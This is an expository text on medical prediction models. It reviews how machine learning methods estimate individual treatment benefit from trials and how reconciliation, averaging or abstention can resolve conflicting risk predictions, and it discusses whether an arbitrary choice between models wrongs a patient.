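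Random errors don't reliably cancel either. Suppose a treatment lowers every patient's risk by 1.3 points, and a model's errors in predicting risk with and without treatment are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, so the model gets the sign wrong for about 32% of patients. Two such models with independent errors would lead to opposite decisions for about 44% of patients, even though the treatment helps everyone. Errors of this size are realistic. In the heart attack data, refitting a regression on resamples of 500 patients changed predictions by 2.3 points on average.

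Solano and colleagues also simulated trials of 250 to 750 patients to test more than 30 methods. On test patients from the same population, the methods predicted the correct sign of the treatment effect 76% of the time on average. Regressions with a penalty on their weights were among the most accurate, but the simulated outcomes were linear, which favoured them.

### How the main methods work

The simplest method, the S-learner, trains a single model with treatment as one of the inputs. The estimated effect for a patient is the difference between the model's predicted risk with treatment and without it. A logistic regression needs interaction terms between treatment and the other inputs, or the estimated effect will have the same sign for everyone. A random forest can find interactions without them, but if treatment has only a weak effect, few of its trees may split on it.

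The T-learner trains one model on the treated patients and another on the untreated patients, then subtracts their predictions. The two models can learn different patterns, but each is trained on only half the data, and any difference in their random errors looks like a treatment effect.

Both are meta-learners, methods that can use any type of prediction model. Other meta-learners model the effect more directly. The X-learner uses the model from one arm of the trial to predict the outcomes that patients in the other arm would have had in that arm, then trains new models on the differences between observed and predicted outcomes. The R-learner first predicts each patient's outcome without knowing their treatment, then models how the remaining error depends on treatment.

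A causal forest is a random forest that splits patients into groups whose treatment effects differ as much as possible, whereas an ordinary forest splits them by risk. Each tree uses one part of the data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects, so that chance patterns behind a split don't also inflate the estimate. If 6 of 40 treated patients and 10 of 40 untreated patients died in one of a tree's final groups, the estimated effect is a 10-point reduction in mortality, with a standard error of about 9 points. Because estimates from a single tree are this imprecise, the method combines many trees.

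A neural network can predict a patient's risk with and without treatment using two output units that share hidden layers. During training, each patient's outcome provides an error signal only for the output that matches the treatment they received. The shared layers learn from both arms, so the two predictions may have more errors in common than those of a T-learner, and these common errors cancel out when one prediction is subtracted from the other to estimate benefit.

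### Twenty-two methods on two trials

In *Do machine learning methods lead to similar individualized treatment rules?*, Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues (2023) measured how often machine learning methods agree about whom to treat. They used data from two trials. The International Stroke Trial (IST) tested aspirin in 19,435 patients, and CRASH-3 tested tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in 9,072 patients with a head injury. For each trial, they trained 22 methods on patients from two-thirds of the hospitals and tested the resulting treatment rules on patients from the rest.

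Fifteen of the methods were meta-learners: five based on logistic regression, five on random forests, and five on random forests with cross-fitting, which trains and predicts on different patients to limit overfitting. The other seven included a causal forest and two methods, outcome weighted learning and contrast weighted learning, that derive a treatment rule without first estimating effects.

The share of test patients who would get the drug varied enormously.

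| Method | Aspirin (IST) | Tranexamic acid (CRASH-3) |
|---|---|---|
| T-learner with logistic regression | 57% | 80% |
| T-learner with random forests | 52% | 51% |
| Causal forest | 90% | 91% |
| Outcome weighted learning | 90% | 100% |
| Contrast weighted learning | 11% | 0% |

Bouvier and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is Pearson's correlation applied to two sets of yes/no decisions. In IST, both measures ranged from 0.77 to 1 among the five meta-learners based on logistic regression. The meta-learners based on random forests agreed moderately to strongly with each other, but less with those based on logistic regression. There was almost no correlation between most other methods. The pattern in CRASH-3 was similar.

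The paper shows most individual values only as colours in a heat map, but the shares in the table limit what those values can be. In IST, the causal forest and contrast weighted learning must disagree on at least 78% of patients, with a kappa of at most 0.03. The causal forest and the T-learner with logistic regression must disagree on at least 33%, with a kappa of at most 0.26. In CRASH-3, outcome weighted learning and contrast weighted learning disagree on every patient.

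Some similar methods must agree for mathematical reasons. An S-learner that uses logistic regression with an interaction between treatment and every input is equivalent to a T-learner with two logistic regressions, which probably explains why the two had identical results in both trials. A-learning and the modified covariate method also produced identical rules in IST. In a trial with equal randomisation, one method's score is double the other's, so the signs always match.

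The rules did little for patients in the test data. In IST, an estimated 39.6% of patients would be alive and independent at six months if everyone got aspirin, compared with 38.0% if nobody did. If treatment followed the rule from the T-learner with logistic regression, the estimate was 38.8%, or 8 fewer good outcomes per 1,000 patients than treating everyone. The standard errors were about 0.9 percentage points, so this loss is uncertain. Only five of the 22 rules had a better estimate than treating everyone, and for three of those five the gain was less than half a percentage point.

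The exceptions were A-learning and the modified covariate method, which seemed to work very well in CRASH-3. The drug raised survival by 24 percentage points among patients they selected for treatment and lowered it by 21 among the others. Bouvier and colleagues note that the selected patients match those who benefited in the original trial. But the published figures are inconsistent. The two effects average about 22 points, so following the rule should improve survival by about that much compared with doing the opposite, yet the survival rates reported for the same rule imply a gain of only about 10 points. The two calculations agree closely for all the other methods, so the researchers may have made an error in evaluating these two.

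### Measures of predicted benefit

Researchers can check predicted treatment effects for groups of patients, though not for a single patient. They group test patients by predicted effect and compare death rates between the treated and untreated patients in each group. If the predictions are right, the observed effect should be largest in the group with the largest predicted effect.

The c-for-benefit is a version of the C statistic for treatment effects. Researchers calculate it by matching each treated patient with an untreated patient who has a similar predicted benefit. If only the untreated patient died, the pair counts as showing benefit. If only the treated patient died, it counts as harm, and otherwise as no effect. The c-for-benefit is the probability that, when two pairs have different results, the pair with the better result also had the larger predicted benefit. A value of 0.5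 is no better than chance. Bouvier and colleagues note that values above 0.6 are rare, since a pair's result depends mostly on luck.

A second measure, the calibration-based pseudo R-squared, asks whether the predicted effects are more accurate than simply giving every patient the average effect:

1 − Σ wₖ |predicted effectₖ − observed effectₖ| / Σ wₖ |average effect − observed effectₖ|

Here k is a group of patients with similar predicted effects, and wₖ is its share of all patients. A perfect model scores 1, a model that does only as well as predicting the average effect for everyone scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0.

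Chen and colleagues also used the model-based concordance for benefit, which replaces the observed outcomes with predicted ones. This avoids the arbitrary matching of patients, but if the predictions come from the model under test, the measure can't detect errors in them.

### Seventeen methods on two stroke trials

Chen and colleagues applied 17 methods to IST and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial (CAST), which had 21,106 patients. They trained each method on a random two-thirds of each trial's patients and tested it on the rest. The results below are for death or dependency at six months in IST. BART adds up many small decision trees, and a Bayesian causal forest uses similar trees to model treatment effects. GANITE is a neural network that learns to fill in each patient's missing outcome.

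| Method | c-for-benefit, training | c-for-benefit, test | Pseudo R-squared, training | Pseudo R-squared, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner, logistic regression | 0.541 | 0.502 | 0.685 | −1.701 |
| T-learner, random forest | 0.972 | 0.491 | 0.245 | −5.855 |
| X-learner, BART | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.430 | 0.426 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.062 | −0.014 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 | 0.083 | 0.053 |
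| GANITE | 0.519 | 0.512 | −0.647 | −1.870 |

All 17 methods had a c-for-benefit between 0.49 and 0.52 on the test patients. The T-learner with logistic regression predicted the outcomes themselves well, but its predicted effects were 2.7 times as far from the observed effects as the average effect was. Its model-based concordance did not reflect these errors, barely changing from 0.553 in training to 0.551 in testing.

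The random forest's near-perfect 0.972 in training probably comes from overfitting. The forest trained on treated patients predicts a high risk for those who died. The forest trained on untreated patients wasn't trained on them, so it predicts a more ordinary risk, and the difference looks like harm from aspirin. For untreated patients who died, the difference looks like benefit. The predicted effects therefore largely repeat the outcomes in the training data.

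Chen and colleagues repeated the random split up to 1,000 times, trained on European patients and tested on others, merged the two trials, and trained on one trial and tested on the other. In each case, the patterns in the training data did not hold in the test data, so the failure didn't depend on one unlucky split.

They concluded that no method was consistently reliable, partly because none scored close to 1 in both training and test data. That standard is too strict. If the test patients in IST form five equal groups, the observed effect in each has a standard error of about 2.8 points. When true effects vary by only a point or two, this noise would keep even a perfect model's pseudo R-squared far below 1. The X-learner with BART did about as well in testing as in training, but it had the best test score of the 16 methods with a pseudo R-squared, so its result may be partly due to luck.

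Chen and colleagues also simulated trials in which they knew the true effects. When treatment effects depended on the recorded variables through a logistic model, the T-learner with logistic regression estimated them accurately, while the causal forest and the T-learner with random forests did poorly. Plots of predicted against observed effects differed between training and test data only for the methods that did poorly, which suggests comparing the training and test plots is a useful check. When the researchers supplied only variables that hardly changed the treatment's effect, the methods failed to estimate individual effects.

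### Why predicted benefit fails on new patients

Both studies used IST, so they are not independent evidence about how these methods perform in general. Their results have four main explanations, and more than one could be true.

Overfitting explains why results that looked good in training collapsed in testing, but not why the methods that limit overfitting found so little. The Bayesian causal forest had the same c-for-benefit of 0.524 in training and testing, so it didn't overfit by that measure, but it was barely better than chance. Cross-fitting didn't help the random forest meta-learners in IST either, where their test values ranged from 0.498 to 0.504 without it and from 0.497 to 0.501 with it.

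Aspirin's effect may hardly vary between patients. Bouvier and colleagues compared logistic regressions with and without interactions between treatment and the other inputs. The interactions were not statistically significant in either trial, and in IST they accounted for only 0.7% of the predictive information.

Even then, the effect in percentage points would vary with a patient's risk. If aspirin multiplies everyone's odds of a bad outcome by 0.9, it lowers a 50% risk by 2.6 points and a 5% risk by 0.5 points. But aspirin would help everyone, so a rule that withheld it from half of patients would do harm unless side effects outweighed the smaller benefits.

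The trials may also be too small. At IST's outcome rates, the average effect has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the difference in effect between two halves of the trial has one of about 1.4 points. The trial would have at least an 80% chance of detecting such a difference only if it were at least about 3.9 points, three times aspirin's average effect. A test set one-third the size can measure the difference only to within about 5 points either way. *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* notes that trials typically have enough patients to detect average effects but not effects in individual participants.

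Finally, the variables that determine who benefits may be missing. The models for IST had 19 variables and those for CRASH-3 had only six. If the benefit depends on something nobody recorded, adding more patients with the same variables won't help. Chen and colleagues' simulation shows that missing variables could have caused the failures they saw, but it can't show that they did.

Overfitting is the best-supported explanation for the collapse between training and test data. The results can't distinguish between the other three explanations, but they make it unlikely that benefit varies greatly with the recorded variables, at least in a simple pattern. The T-learner with logistic regression found such variation in the simulations but not in the real trials. For aspirin after a stroke, the average effect is therefore a better guide than any of these rules.

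### Findings that held in other patients

Other trials have produced more convincing results. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 reports that used trial data to predict who benefits. Of 41 analyses that modelled treatment effects directly, 31 claimed to find variation, but the reviewers judged only 10 of these claims credible. Nine of those 10 analyses had tested their predictions on a separate group of patients.

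The review also found contradictions. Two teams applied causal forests to the same two trials of intensive blood pressure treatment, and only one found that the effect varied among patients. In another report, the evidence for variation depended on the algorithm and even on the random seed.

A simpler approach was more successful. It predicts each patient's risk of the outcome and then checks whether the treatment effect changes with that risk. The reviewers found 20 of 23 claims based on this approach credible. However, their criteria favoured it because it tests only one source of variation. Two of the reviewers had also helped write the guidelines that recommend it.

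Buell, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adults*, trained a model on 1,682 patients from a US trial in which doctors aimed for either a lower or a higher oxygen level in the blood. They then tested it on 965 patients from a second trial in Australia and New Zealand. Neither trial had found a difference in deaths on average.

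In the second trial, among the third of patients predicted to benefit most from a higher target, mortality was 13.0 percentage points higher with the lower target (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 22.6). Among the third predicted to benefit most from a lower target, mortality was 6.1 points lower with that target, but the confidence interval included zero. The c-for-benefit was 0.55, and the model did worse when the researchers swapped the training and test trials.

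Buell and colleagues compared six algorithms on the first trial and applied only the best one to the second, so this isn't evidence that different methods agree. *Restrictive Oxygen Use Did Not Improve Outcomes in the UK ROX Study* (Skrifvars and Aneman, 2025) discusses a later trial that again found no average benefit from restricting oxygen. That result is compatible with the model, since opposite effects can cancel out in an average, but the model still needs testing on that trial's patients.

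Selby and colleagues compared two types of diabetes drug using data from two trials. With both a penalised regression and a causal forest, they found that the drugs' relative effect on blood sugar varied between patients. The regression's predictions then held up well in a separate group of 18,741 patients. Blood sugar suits this kind of analysis because every patient provides a measurement, whereas death rates provide much less information per patient. But the 18,741 patients came from an observational study, so doctors had chosen their drugs. The regression also predicted better than the causal forest.

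Two methods have also agreed across two trials, with neither finding significant variation in treatment effect in either trial. In *Differentiated effect of hypothermia versus normothermia after cardiac arrest by neurological status*, Lileikyte, Marinho and colleagues (2026) studied whether cooling to 33 °C helps some patients more than others. They used a causal forest and BART on each trial separately and then on all 2,789 patients together. In the combined data, the estimated effects on six-month mortality ranged from −1.2 to +2.1 points with the causal forest and from −0.5 to +1.5 with BART.

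Both methods pull uncertain estimates towards the average, so both could give a similar narrow range even if the true effects varied more. About half of these patients died, so the effect would have to differ by about 11 points between two halves of the combined data for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

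## Whether one prediction is right and how to settle a conflict

### The reference class problem

Stern (2010) argues in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* that a patient has no single true risk. When one model gives a patient a 10% risk and another gives 20%, a doctor will naturally ask which is right, but this assumes that such a risk exists.

Every patient belongs to many groups with different outcome rates. A 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure can be counted among 65-year-old women, people with high blood pressure, or 65-year-old women with high blood pressure. The reference class problem is the question of which group's rate should count as her risk. The logician John Venn described it in 1866.

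The 400-patient clinic has the same problem. For a patient with only feature 1, model A predicts 20%, the outcome rate among all patients with feature 1. Model B predicts 10%, the rate among all patients without feature 2. Among patients with feature 1 but not feature 2, the rate is 15%. All three figures are correct for a group that includes this patient.

The narrowest group is the narrowest only because the clinic recorded just two features, so it isn't necessarily the best choice, even though it uses everything the clinic knows. If half of these patients smoke, the 15% rate might split into 10% for non-smokers and 20% for smokers. With enough features, the patient would be in a group of one, with no outcome rate to observe.

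Stern illustrates the point with six patients, three of whom have the outcome. If a method puts two of those three and one of the other patients in a high-risk group, the outcome rate is 67% in that group and 33% in the low-risk group. There are nine ways to form these groups, all with the same calibration and discrimination, and every patient is high-risk under some of them and low-risk under others.

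Stern describes a study in which Lemeshow and colleagues applied two models that predict death in intensive care, APACHE II and MPM II, to 11,320 patients. The models had similar discrimination and calibration, and their predictions differed by 1 percentage point on average. But for 19% of patients the predictions were 10 to 20 points apart, and for another 20% they were more than 20 points apart.

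These two models shared only three risk factors (coma, creatinine and blood oxygen level), out of 12 in one and 13 in the other. Stern concludes that a predicted risk always depends on which risk factors the model uses, and that adding more can improve discrimination without bringing the prediction closer to a "true" risk. On this view, risk models are good for sorting a population into groups, for example to allocate resources, but less suitable for deciding one patient's care.

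The argument is weaker when both models receive the same patient profile, as a random forest and a neural network would in a fair comparison. The profile then defines one group with one outcome rate, so two different predictions can't both match it. But the hospital may have too few patients with that profile to measure the rate.

### Testing two forecasts where they conflict

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, accept that nobody can measure one person's probability of an outcome. They compare two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose half of all days at random before time began, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the others. Nobody could ever tell the two worlds apart from records of past rainfall.

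However, they argue that two people who trust the same data can't keep disagreeing about the forecasts. If one model predicts a higher risk than the other for a large group of patients, the models also disagree about the group's average risk, which the hospital can measure.

The same test works on Stern's example. Suppose patients 4, 5 and 6 have the outcome, and each patient stands for a thousand similar ones. One method calls patients 1, 4 and 5 high-risk, and another calls 2, 5 and 6 high-risk. In both cases, two of the three high-risk patients have the outcome, as does one of the other three, so each method predicts 67% for its high-risk group and 33% for the rest. The methods are equally good overall, but they disagree about patients 1 and 4, for whom the first predicts 67% and the second 33%. The observed rate for those two is 50%, so both predictions are wrong, and both methods would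 improve by predicting 50% for them.

The test needs enough patients. In the clinic, 15 of the 100 patients with only feature 1 have the outcome. That result would not be surprising if the true rate were 10% or 20%, so it rules out neither model. With 1,000 such patients and 150 outcomes, it would rule out both.

### Reconciliation step by step

Roth and colleagues turn this test into a procedure for correcting the models:

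1. Choose ε, the largest gap between two predictions that doesn't matter, and α, the share of patients that may remain in dispute.
2. Run both models on patients whose records played no part in training either one. Find everyone whose predictions differ by more than ε. If they make up less than α of all patients, stop.
3. Divide the disputed patients into those for whom the first model predicts the higher risk and those for whom the second does.
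4. In each group, subtract each model's average prediction from the observed outcome rate. Square each of the four gaps, multiply it by the group's share of all patients and pick the largest result.
5. Add that gap to the model's prediction for every patient in the group. If the model predicts 20% on average and the observed rate is 15%, each prediction falls by 5 points.
6. Return to step 2 with the corrected model.

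At least one model must fail the comparison in step 4, because the observed rate can't be within ε/2 of both averages when they are more than ε apart.

Each correction also improves the model's Brier score. If a patient has prediction f and outcome y, adding a gap Δ lowers the squared error by

(f − y)² − (f + Δ − y)² = 2Δ(y − f) − Δ²

The average of y − f in the group is Δ, so the average improvement there is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². If the group makes up a share μ of all patients, the overall Brier score falls by μΔ².

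One of the two groups contains at least half of the disputed patients, so each round lowers one model's Brier score by at least (α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8. The procedure rounds its corrections slightly, which at worst halves this improvement. Brier scores can't fall below zero, so if the models start with scores B₁ and B₂, the procedure ends after at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²) rounds. At the end, less than a fraction α of the patients are in dispute, and neither model has a worse Brier score than it started with.

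For new patients these guarantees hold only approximately, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to 1/(α³ε²), so halving the acceptable gap, ε, takes about four times as many patients, and halving the share left in dispute, α, takes about eight times as many. Roth and colleagues call this a remarkably small amount of data because it doesn't depend on how complex the models are. But it is about 1/α² times the number needed to measure the outcome rate in a single group of size α, or 400 times if α is 5%. A hospital with a few thousand records could try the procedure but couldn't rely on the guarantee.

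### Reconciling the 400-patient clinic

Suppose the clinic treats its observed rates as exact and sets ε at 2 percentage points and α at 5%. Models A and B disagree about the 200 patients with exactly one feature. For each of these patients, one model predicts 10% and the other predicts 20%, while the observed rate is 15%. Four corrections, one to each model in each of the two groups, bring both models' predictions to 15% for all 200 patients.

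Each correction lowers a model's Brier score by 0.25 × 0.05² = 0.000625. Each model receives two corrections, so its score falls from 0.125 to 0.12375. The lowest achievable score with these two features is 0.1225.

The models now agree on every patient, but their predictions are still 5 points too high for the patients with neither feature and 5 points too low for those with both. The procedure never examines these 200 patients because the models never disagreed about them. Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees that the models will agree, but not that their predictions will be correct.

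After reconciliation, an ordinary calibration check would reveal the remaining errors. Before, the patients for whom A predicted a 10% risk included 100 with a rate of 5% and 100 with a rate of 15%, so the errors cancelled out. Now only the patients with neither feature still have a 10% prediction, and 5% of them have the outcome. A hospital should therefore check calibration again after reconciling two models.

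Roth and colleagues also mention a variant that groups patients by their pair of predictions and sets each group's risk to its observed rate. In the clinic, the pairs are 10% and 10%, 20% and 10%, 10% and 20%, and 20% and 20%, so the variant would produce the correct risks of 5%, 15%, 15% and 25%. It needs more data than the original procedure when ε is smaller than α. It gets every risk right here only because each pair identifies one patient profile. With twenty features, many profiles would share a pair.

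Neither version can correct errors in the diagnoses, since both treat the recorded outcomes as the truth.

Agreement to within ε may not settle the treatment decision either. All 200 disputed patients in the clinic end up at 15% risk, exactly the treatment threshold, so a rounding error could change the decision for all of them. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) extends the procedure so that the two models also approximately agree on the best action for each person.

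Models will still disagree about some patients. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, who is among the 1% for whom two reconciled models still differ. They suggest that, because so few people are in his position, an institution can send them all to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt. What counts as the benefit of the doubt is clearer in criminal justice than in medicine. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* recommends giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the similarly accurate models predicts. In medicine, using the lowest risk could mean sending a patient with a suspected clot home without a scan.

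### Tests of reconciliation

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran the first tests of the procedure on real data. They used five datasets on subjects such as income, credit and reoffending, none of them clinical. The two models in each pair had Brier scores within 0.05 of each other, but their predictions differed by more than 20 points for at least 5% of people. The procedure finished within seven rounds in all 4,517 runs, although the theoretical limit was at least 344. Disagreement on held-out people fell to zero in nearly every case, and the Brier scores generally improved.

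Allowing the two models' Brier scores to differ by as much as 0.05 is a loose limit. In the clinic, it would allow a comparison between model A and model C, whose predictions are all twice A's. Some of the runs may therefore have corrected a poor model instead of settling a conflict between two good ones.

To combine more than two models, Behzad and colleagues reconciled two, kept one of the results, reconciled it with the next model, and so on. The order affected the final squared error, which on the income data was 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. A hospital that reconciles several models to avoid picking one arbitrarily would therefore still have to pick an arbitrary order.

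This sequential method had a Brier score 0.032 better than majority voting and 0.012 better than picking a model at random. But on the crime-rate data, the researchers compared it with plain averaging, which had a squared error 0.130 lower. When they replaced models with random predictors, majority voting got worse after two or three replacements, while reconciliation held up until no real model was left. Reconciliation had an advantage over voting in this comparison because it used outcome data to correct the models and voting did not.

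Behzad and colleagues also prove that a reconciled model's Brier score is at most 4ε + 3α worse than that of the better starting model. With their settings, this limit is 0.95, which rules out almost nothing because the score ranges from 0 to 1. A related guarantee protects accuracy in minority groups, but only those that make up at least √(4ε + 3α) of the population. This minimum is 97% with their settings, and still 26% with ε at 1 point and α at 1%. The case for the method therefore rests more on the experiments than on these two proofs.

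Reconciliation has also been extended to estimated treatment effects, where it brought pairs of methods that had started far apart into closer agreement. In a clinical trial, reconciling treatment effects would take more patients than reconciling predicted risks, because the same number of patients gives a less precise estimate of an effect than of a rate. Among 1,000 disputed patients with a 20% death rate, the standard error of the observed rate is about 1.3 percentage points. If half of them received the treatment, the standard error of its observed effect is about 2.5 points.

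*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) reconciled sets of 25 models, drawn from a pool that included random forests and neural networks, on four non-clinical datasets. Their version starts with the pairs that disagree most. It moves the less accurate model's predictions towards both the observed outcomes and the average prediction of all 25 models, and keeps a correction only if it improves the Brier score. This reduced the rate of disagreement between pairs of models by 91% to almost 100%. Accuracy changed by −0.7% to +2.6% compared with averaging the original models.

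Reconciliation doesn't correct errors the models share, so Haghighat and colleagues added two other corrections. Local patching shifts a prediction if the model's errors for the five most similar people with known outcomes are mostly in the same direction. Outlier correction finds people whose outcomes the models predicted to be very unlikely and changes those outcomes in the data.

Both corrections would be risky for clinical outcomes that depend partly on chance. Suppose a model correctly gives a patient a 10% risk. If none of five similar patients has the outcome, which has a 59% chance of happening, the patch would lower the prediction to about 0%. Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge that five people are probably too few. As for outliers, about 30 of every 1,000 patients with a 3% risk of death will die. Changing these correctly recorded deaths to survivals would train the models to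 predict that such patients never die.

### Averaging, or choosing one model

A hospital can also respond to a conflict without correcting either model. The table shows what several policies would do in the 400-patient clinic, where 60 patients have the outcome and the treatment threshold is 15%.

| Policy | Patients treated | With the outcome among them | Referred to a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
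| Use model A alone | 200 | 40 | 0 |
| Pick A or B at random for each patient | about 200 | about 40 | 0 |
| Average the two predictions | 300 | 55 | 0 |
| Treat only if both models flag the patient | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Abstain when the models conflict | 100 | 25 | 200 |

The first four policies have the same net benefit at this threshold. The 200 disputed patients have a 15% risk, at which the benefits and harms of treatment balance, so treating all, half or none of them does not change the total.

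At other thresholds, averaging is better than using model A. Averaging still leads to treatment for all 200 disputed patients at 12%, which is now the right decision, and for none of them at 18%, which is also right. Model A leads to treatment for half of them at both thresholds. At 12%, the net benefit of averaging is equivalent to 21.6 correctly treated patients, compared with 18.2 for model A. At 18%, the figures are 8.5 and 4.9.

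The gain from averaging depends on how much the models disagree. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use the identity

Brier score of the average = (B₁ + B₂)/2 − D/4

where D is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. In the clinic, D is 0.005, so the averaged model scores 0.125 − 0.00125 = 0.12375. That is the same score as after reconciliation, and the predictions are the same too, although averaging needs no outcome data. The two methods match here only because the observed rate for the disputed patients happens to be midway between the predictions. If it had been 20% for patients with only feature 1, averaging would have moved A away from the right answer, and reconciliation would have corrected only B.

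Averaging can also be worse than using the better model. If two models score 0.100 and 0.120 and D is 0.02, the average scores 0.105. The averaged predictions are also too close together, at 10% and 20% for groups with rates of 5% and 25%, so they need recalibrating before clinical use. A combination of models is also harder to explain to a patient than a single formula.

Averaging many models can prevent some conflicts. Eaton and colleagues study stacking, which trains several models and then fits a regression to combine their predictions. They prove that the expected squared difference between two independently built stacks of k models is at most four times the improvement in squared error from doubling k. If going from 50 models to 100 would lower the squared error by 0.0005, two separate stacks of 50 will typically differ by no more than about 4.5 percentage points. A hospital could therefore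 keep doubling the number of models until the error on held-out patients stops falling. The result applies only to stacks built in the same way, so it doesn't cover differences between a stack of forests and a stack of networks. It also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the error can level off while still high.

Using a single model takes less computation than averaging several. Lockfisch and colleagues found that networks with high validation scores often did worse on the test set, and vice versa. When many models are nearly tied, choosing the one with the best validation score is close to choosing at random. In tests by Haghighat and colleagues, the best single model was slightly more accurate than the average on three of the four datasets. Picking a model at random for each person was less accurate on all four, by 1% to 4%. In a hospital, it could also give the same patient a different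 answer the next day.

Miller and Blume prefer the more stable of two equally accurate models, because retraining it is less likely to change a patient's treatment. But a stable model can keep making the same mistake about the same patient. A hospital should write down whatever rule it uses before seeing which patients would be treated under each model.

### Showing clinicians the disagreement

A hospital could show the doctor both predictions instead of settling the conflict. Stern describes a study of 491 women with a family history of breast cancer, in which two estimates of each woman's risk were only moderately correlated (0.55). McTiernan and colleagues, who ran the study, suggested that presenting both might be best.

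A narrow range can be misleading. A doctor in the 400-patient clinic would see a range of 10–20% for a patient with only feature 1, which includes the observed rate of 15%. For a patient with neither feature, both models predict 10%, so the range would have no width, even though the rate is 5%.

There is little evidence about how clinicians respond to conflicting predictions. Lockfisch and colleagues leave the effect on clinical decisions to future research. The closest experiment took place in college admissions. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different historical data from a selective US university. The models gave over 70% of applicants different scores on a ten-point scale. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.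 Showing officers the higher score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart.

This result may not carry over to hospitals. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university used the scores as a rough guide with no cut-off, whereas a clinical model often triggers an alert or a scan at a fixed threshold. Each officer also saw only one score per applicant, so the experiment didn't test how people react to conflicting scores.

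The result also doesn't show that the officers corrected the models' errors. It would have been the same if they had ignored the scores completely, in which case the models would have been harmless but useless. Other evidence is mixed. Lee and colleagues cite one study in which child-welfare workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, and another in which people overseeing an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

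### Abstention

When its models conflict, a hospital can also withhold the prediction and pass the case to a clinician. This makes the remaining predictions more accurate, but fewer patients receive one.

In an invented example, several yes/no models each assess 1,000 patients. All of them are right about 850 patients and wrong about 50. For the other 100, each model is independently right half the time. A single model is therefore wrong about 50 + 50 = 100 patients. If the hospital uses a prediction only when all its models agree, the expected results are:

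| Models | Patients with a prediction | Wrong predictions | Error rate | Referred to a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 950 | 75 | 7.9% | 50 |
| 5 | 906 | 53 | 5.9% | 94 |
| 10 | 900 | 50 | 5.6% | 100 |

Using five models instead of one cuts the error rate by about two-fifths but requires 94 referrals. Using ten instead of five lowers it very little further, because every model makes the same 50 errors. Lockfisch and colleagues saw this limit on chest X-rays, where unanimous groups of networks still made the same mistakes.

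The benefit to patients depends on how accurately clinicians judge the referred cases. A single model would have made 47 errors on the 94 patients whom five models refer. If clinicians are right about 80% of the 94, they make about 19 errors, and total errors fall from 100 to 72. If they are right only half the time, the total stays at 100 despite the 94 reviews. Clinicians' accuracy on ordinary patients may not predict their accuracy on the referred cases, which could be difficult for doctors too.

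Banerjee and colleagues distinguish two ways abstention can go wrong. An "audit cost" is an expert review of a prediction that was already right, and an "audit risk" is a wrong prediction that nobody reviews. With five models in the example, there are about 47 audit costs and 53 audit risks. Their own rule uses both how strongly the models agree and how much each model's prediction changes when its input changes slightly. In tests on language models, using several models left fewer errors unreviewed than using one, but moderately increased referrals. However, they assume that the expert is always right, which would make the benefit look larger than it would be in a hospital.

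Abstention can also be too expensive to use. In the 400-patient clinic, it would refer half of all patients.

### Whether an arbitrary choice wrongs the patient

Suppose the clinic adopts model A, and a patient with only feature 2 goes untreated. Under model B, the same patient would have received treatment. The patient might object:

1. The two models are equally good but conflict about me.
2. The choice between them was arbitrary.
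3. It is wrong for my treatment to depend on an arbitrary choice.
4. So the clinic has wronged me.

The first premise is true if "equally good" means equally accurate overall. But Roth and colleagues point out that when two such models disagree about many patients, the hospital can use the disagreements to improve at least one of them. If the hospital has enough data to do this and doesn't, the patient can complain that it used a model it could have improved, which is a stronger complaint than arbitrariness.

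The second premise depends on what "arbitrary" means. The clinic has a good reason to use some model, but overall accuracy gives it no reason to prefer A to B. It could choose A because A is cheaper, easier to explain or more stable. The choice would then have a reason, but one unrelated to this patient's health.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman reject the third premise as a general rule. Writing mainly about hiring and lending, they argue that an employer that uses a poor test to choose staff may be acting against its own interests, but has no duty to applicants to pursue those interests efficiently. In Lockfisch and colleagues' summary of the view, an isolated arbitrary decision isn't wrong in itself unless some other right entitles the person to a non-arbitrary one.

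Creel and Hellman see a problem when many institutions use the same system, because it can then shut the same person out everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) explains how Creel defends this objection with contractualism, the theory that an arrangement is wrong if someone could reasonably reject it. The people shut out could reasonably reject the shared system if a feasible, low-cost alternative would shut out fewer people, not just different ones.

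If every hospital used model A with a threshold of 12%, patients with only feature 2 would go untreated everywhere, and a second opinion wouldn't help them. Switching every hospital to model B would only move the problem to patients with feature 1. Averaging the two models would treat both groups with little extra burden, so by this test, patients with only feature 2 could reasonably reject the use of A alone.

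*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* is sceptical of Creel's focus on whether an algorithm lets an applicant through to a human recruiter rather than on whether the applicant gets the job. By the same reasoning, a model's failure to flag a patient matters much less if a doctor examines the patient anyway and orders the right treatment.

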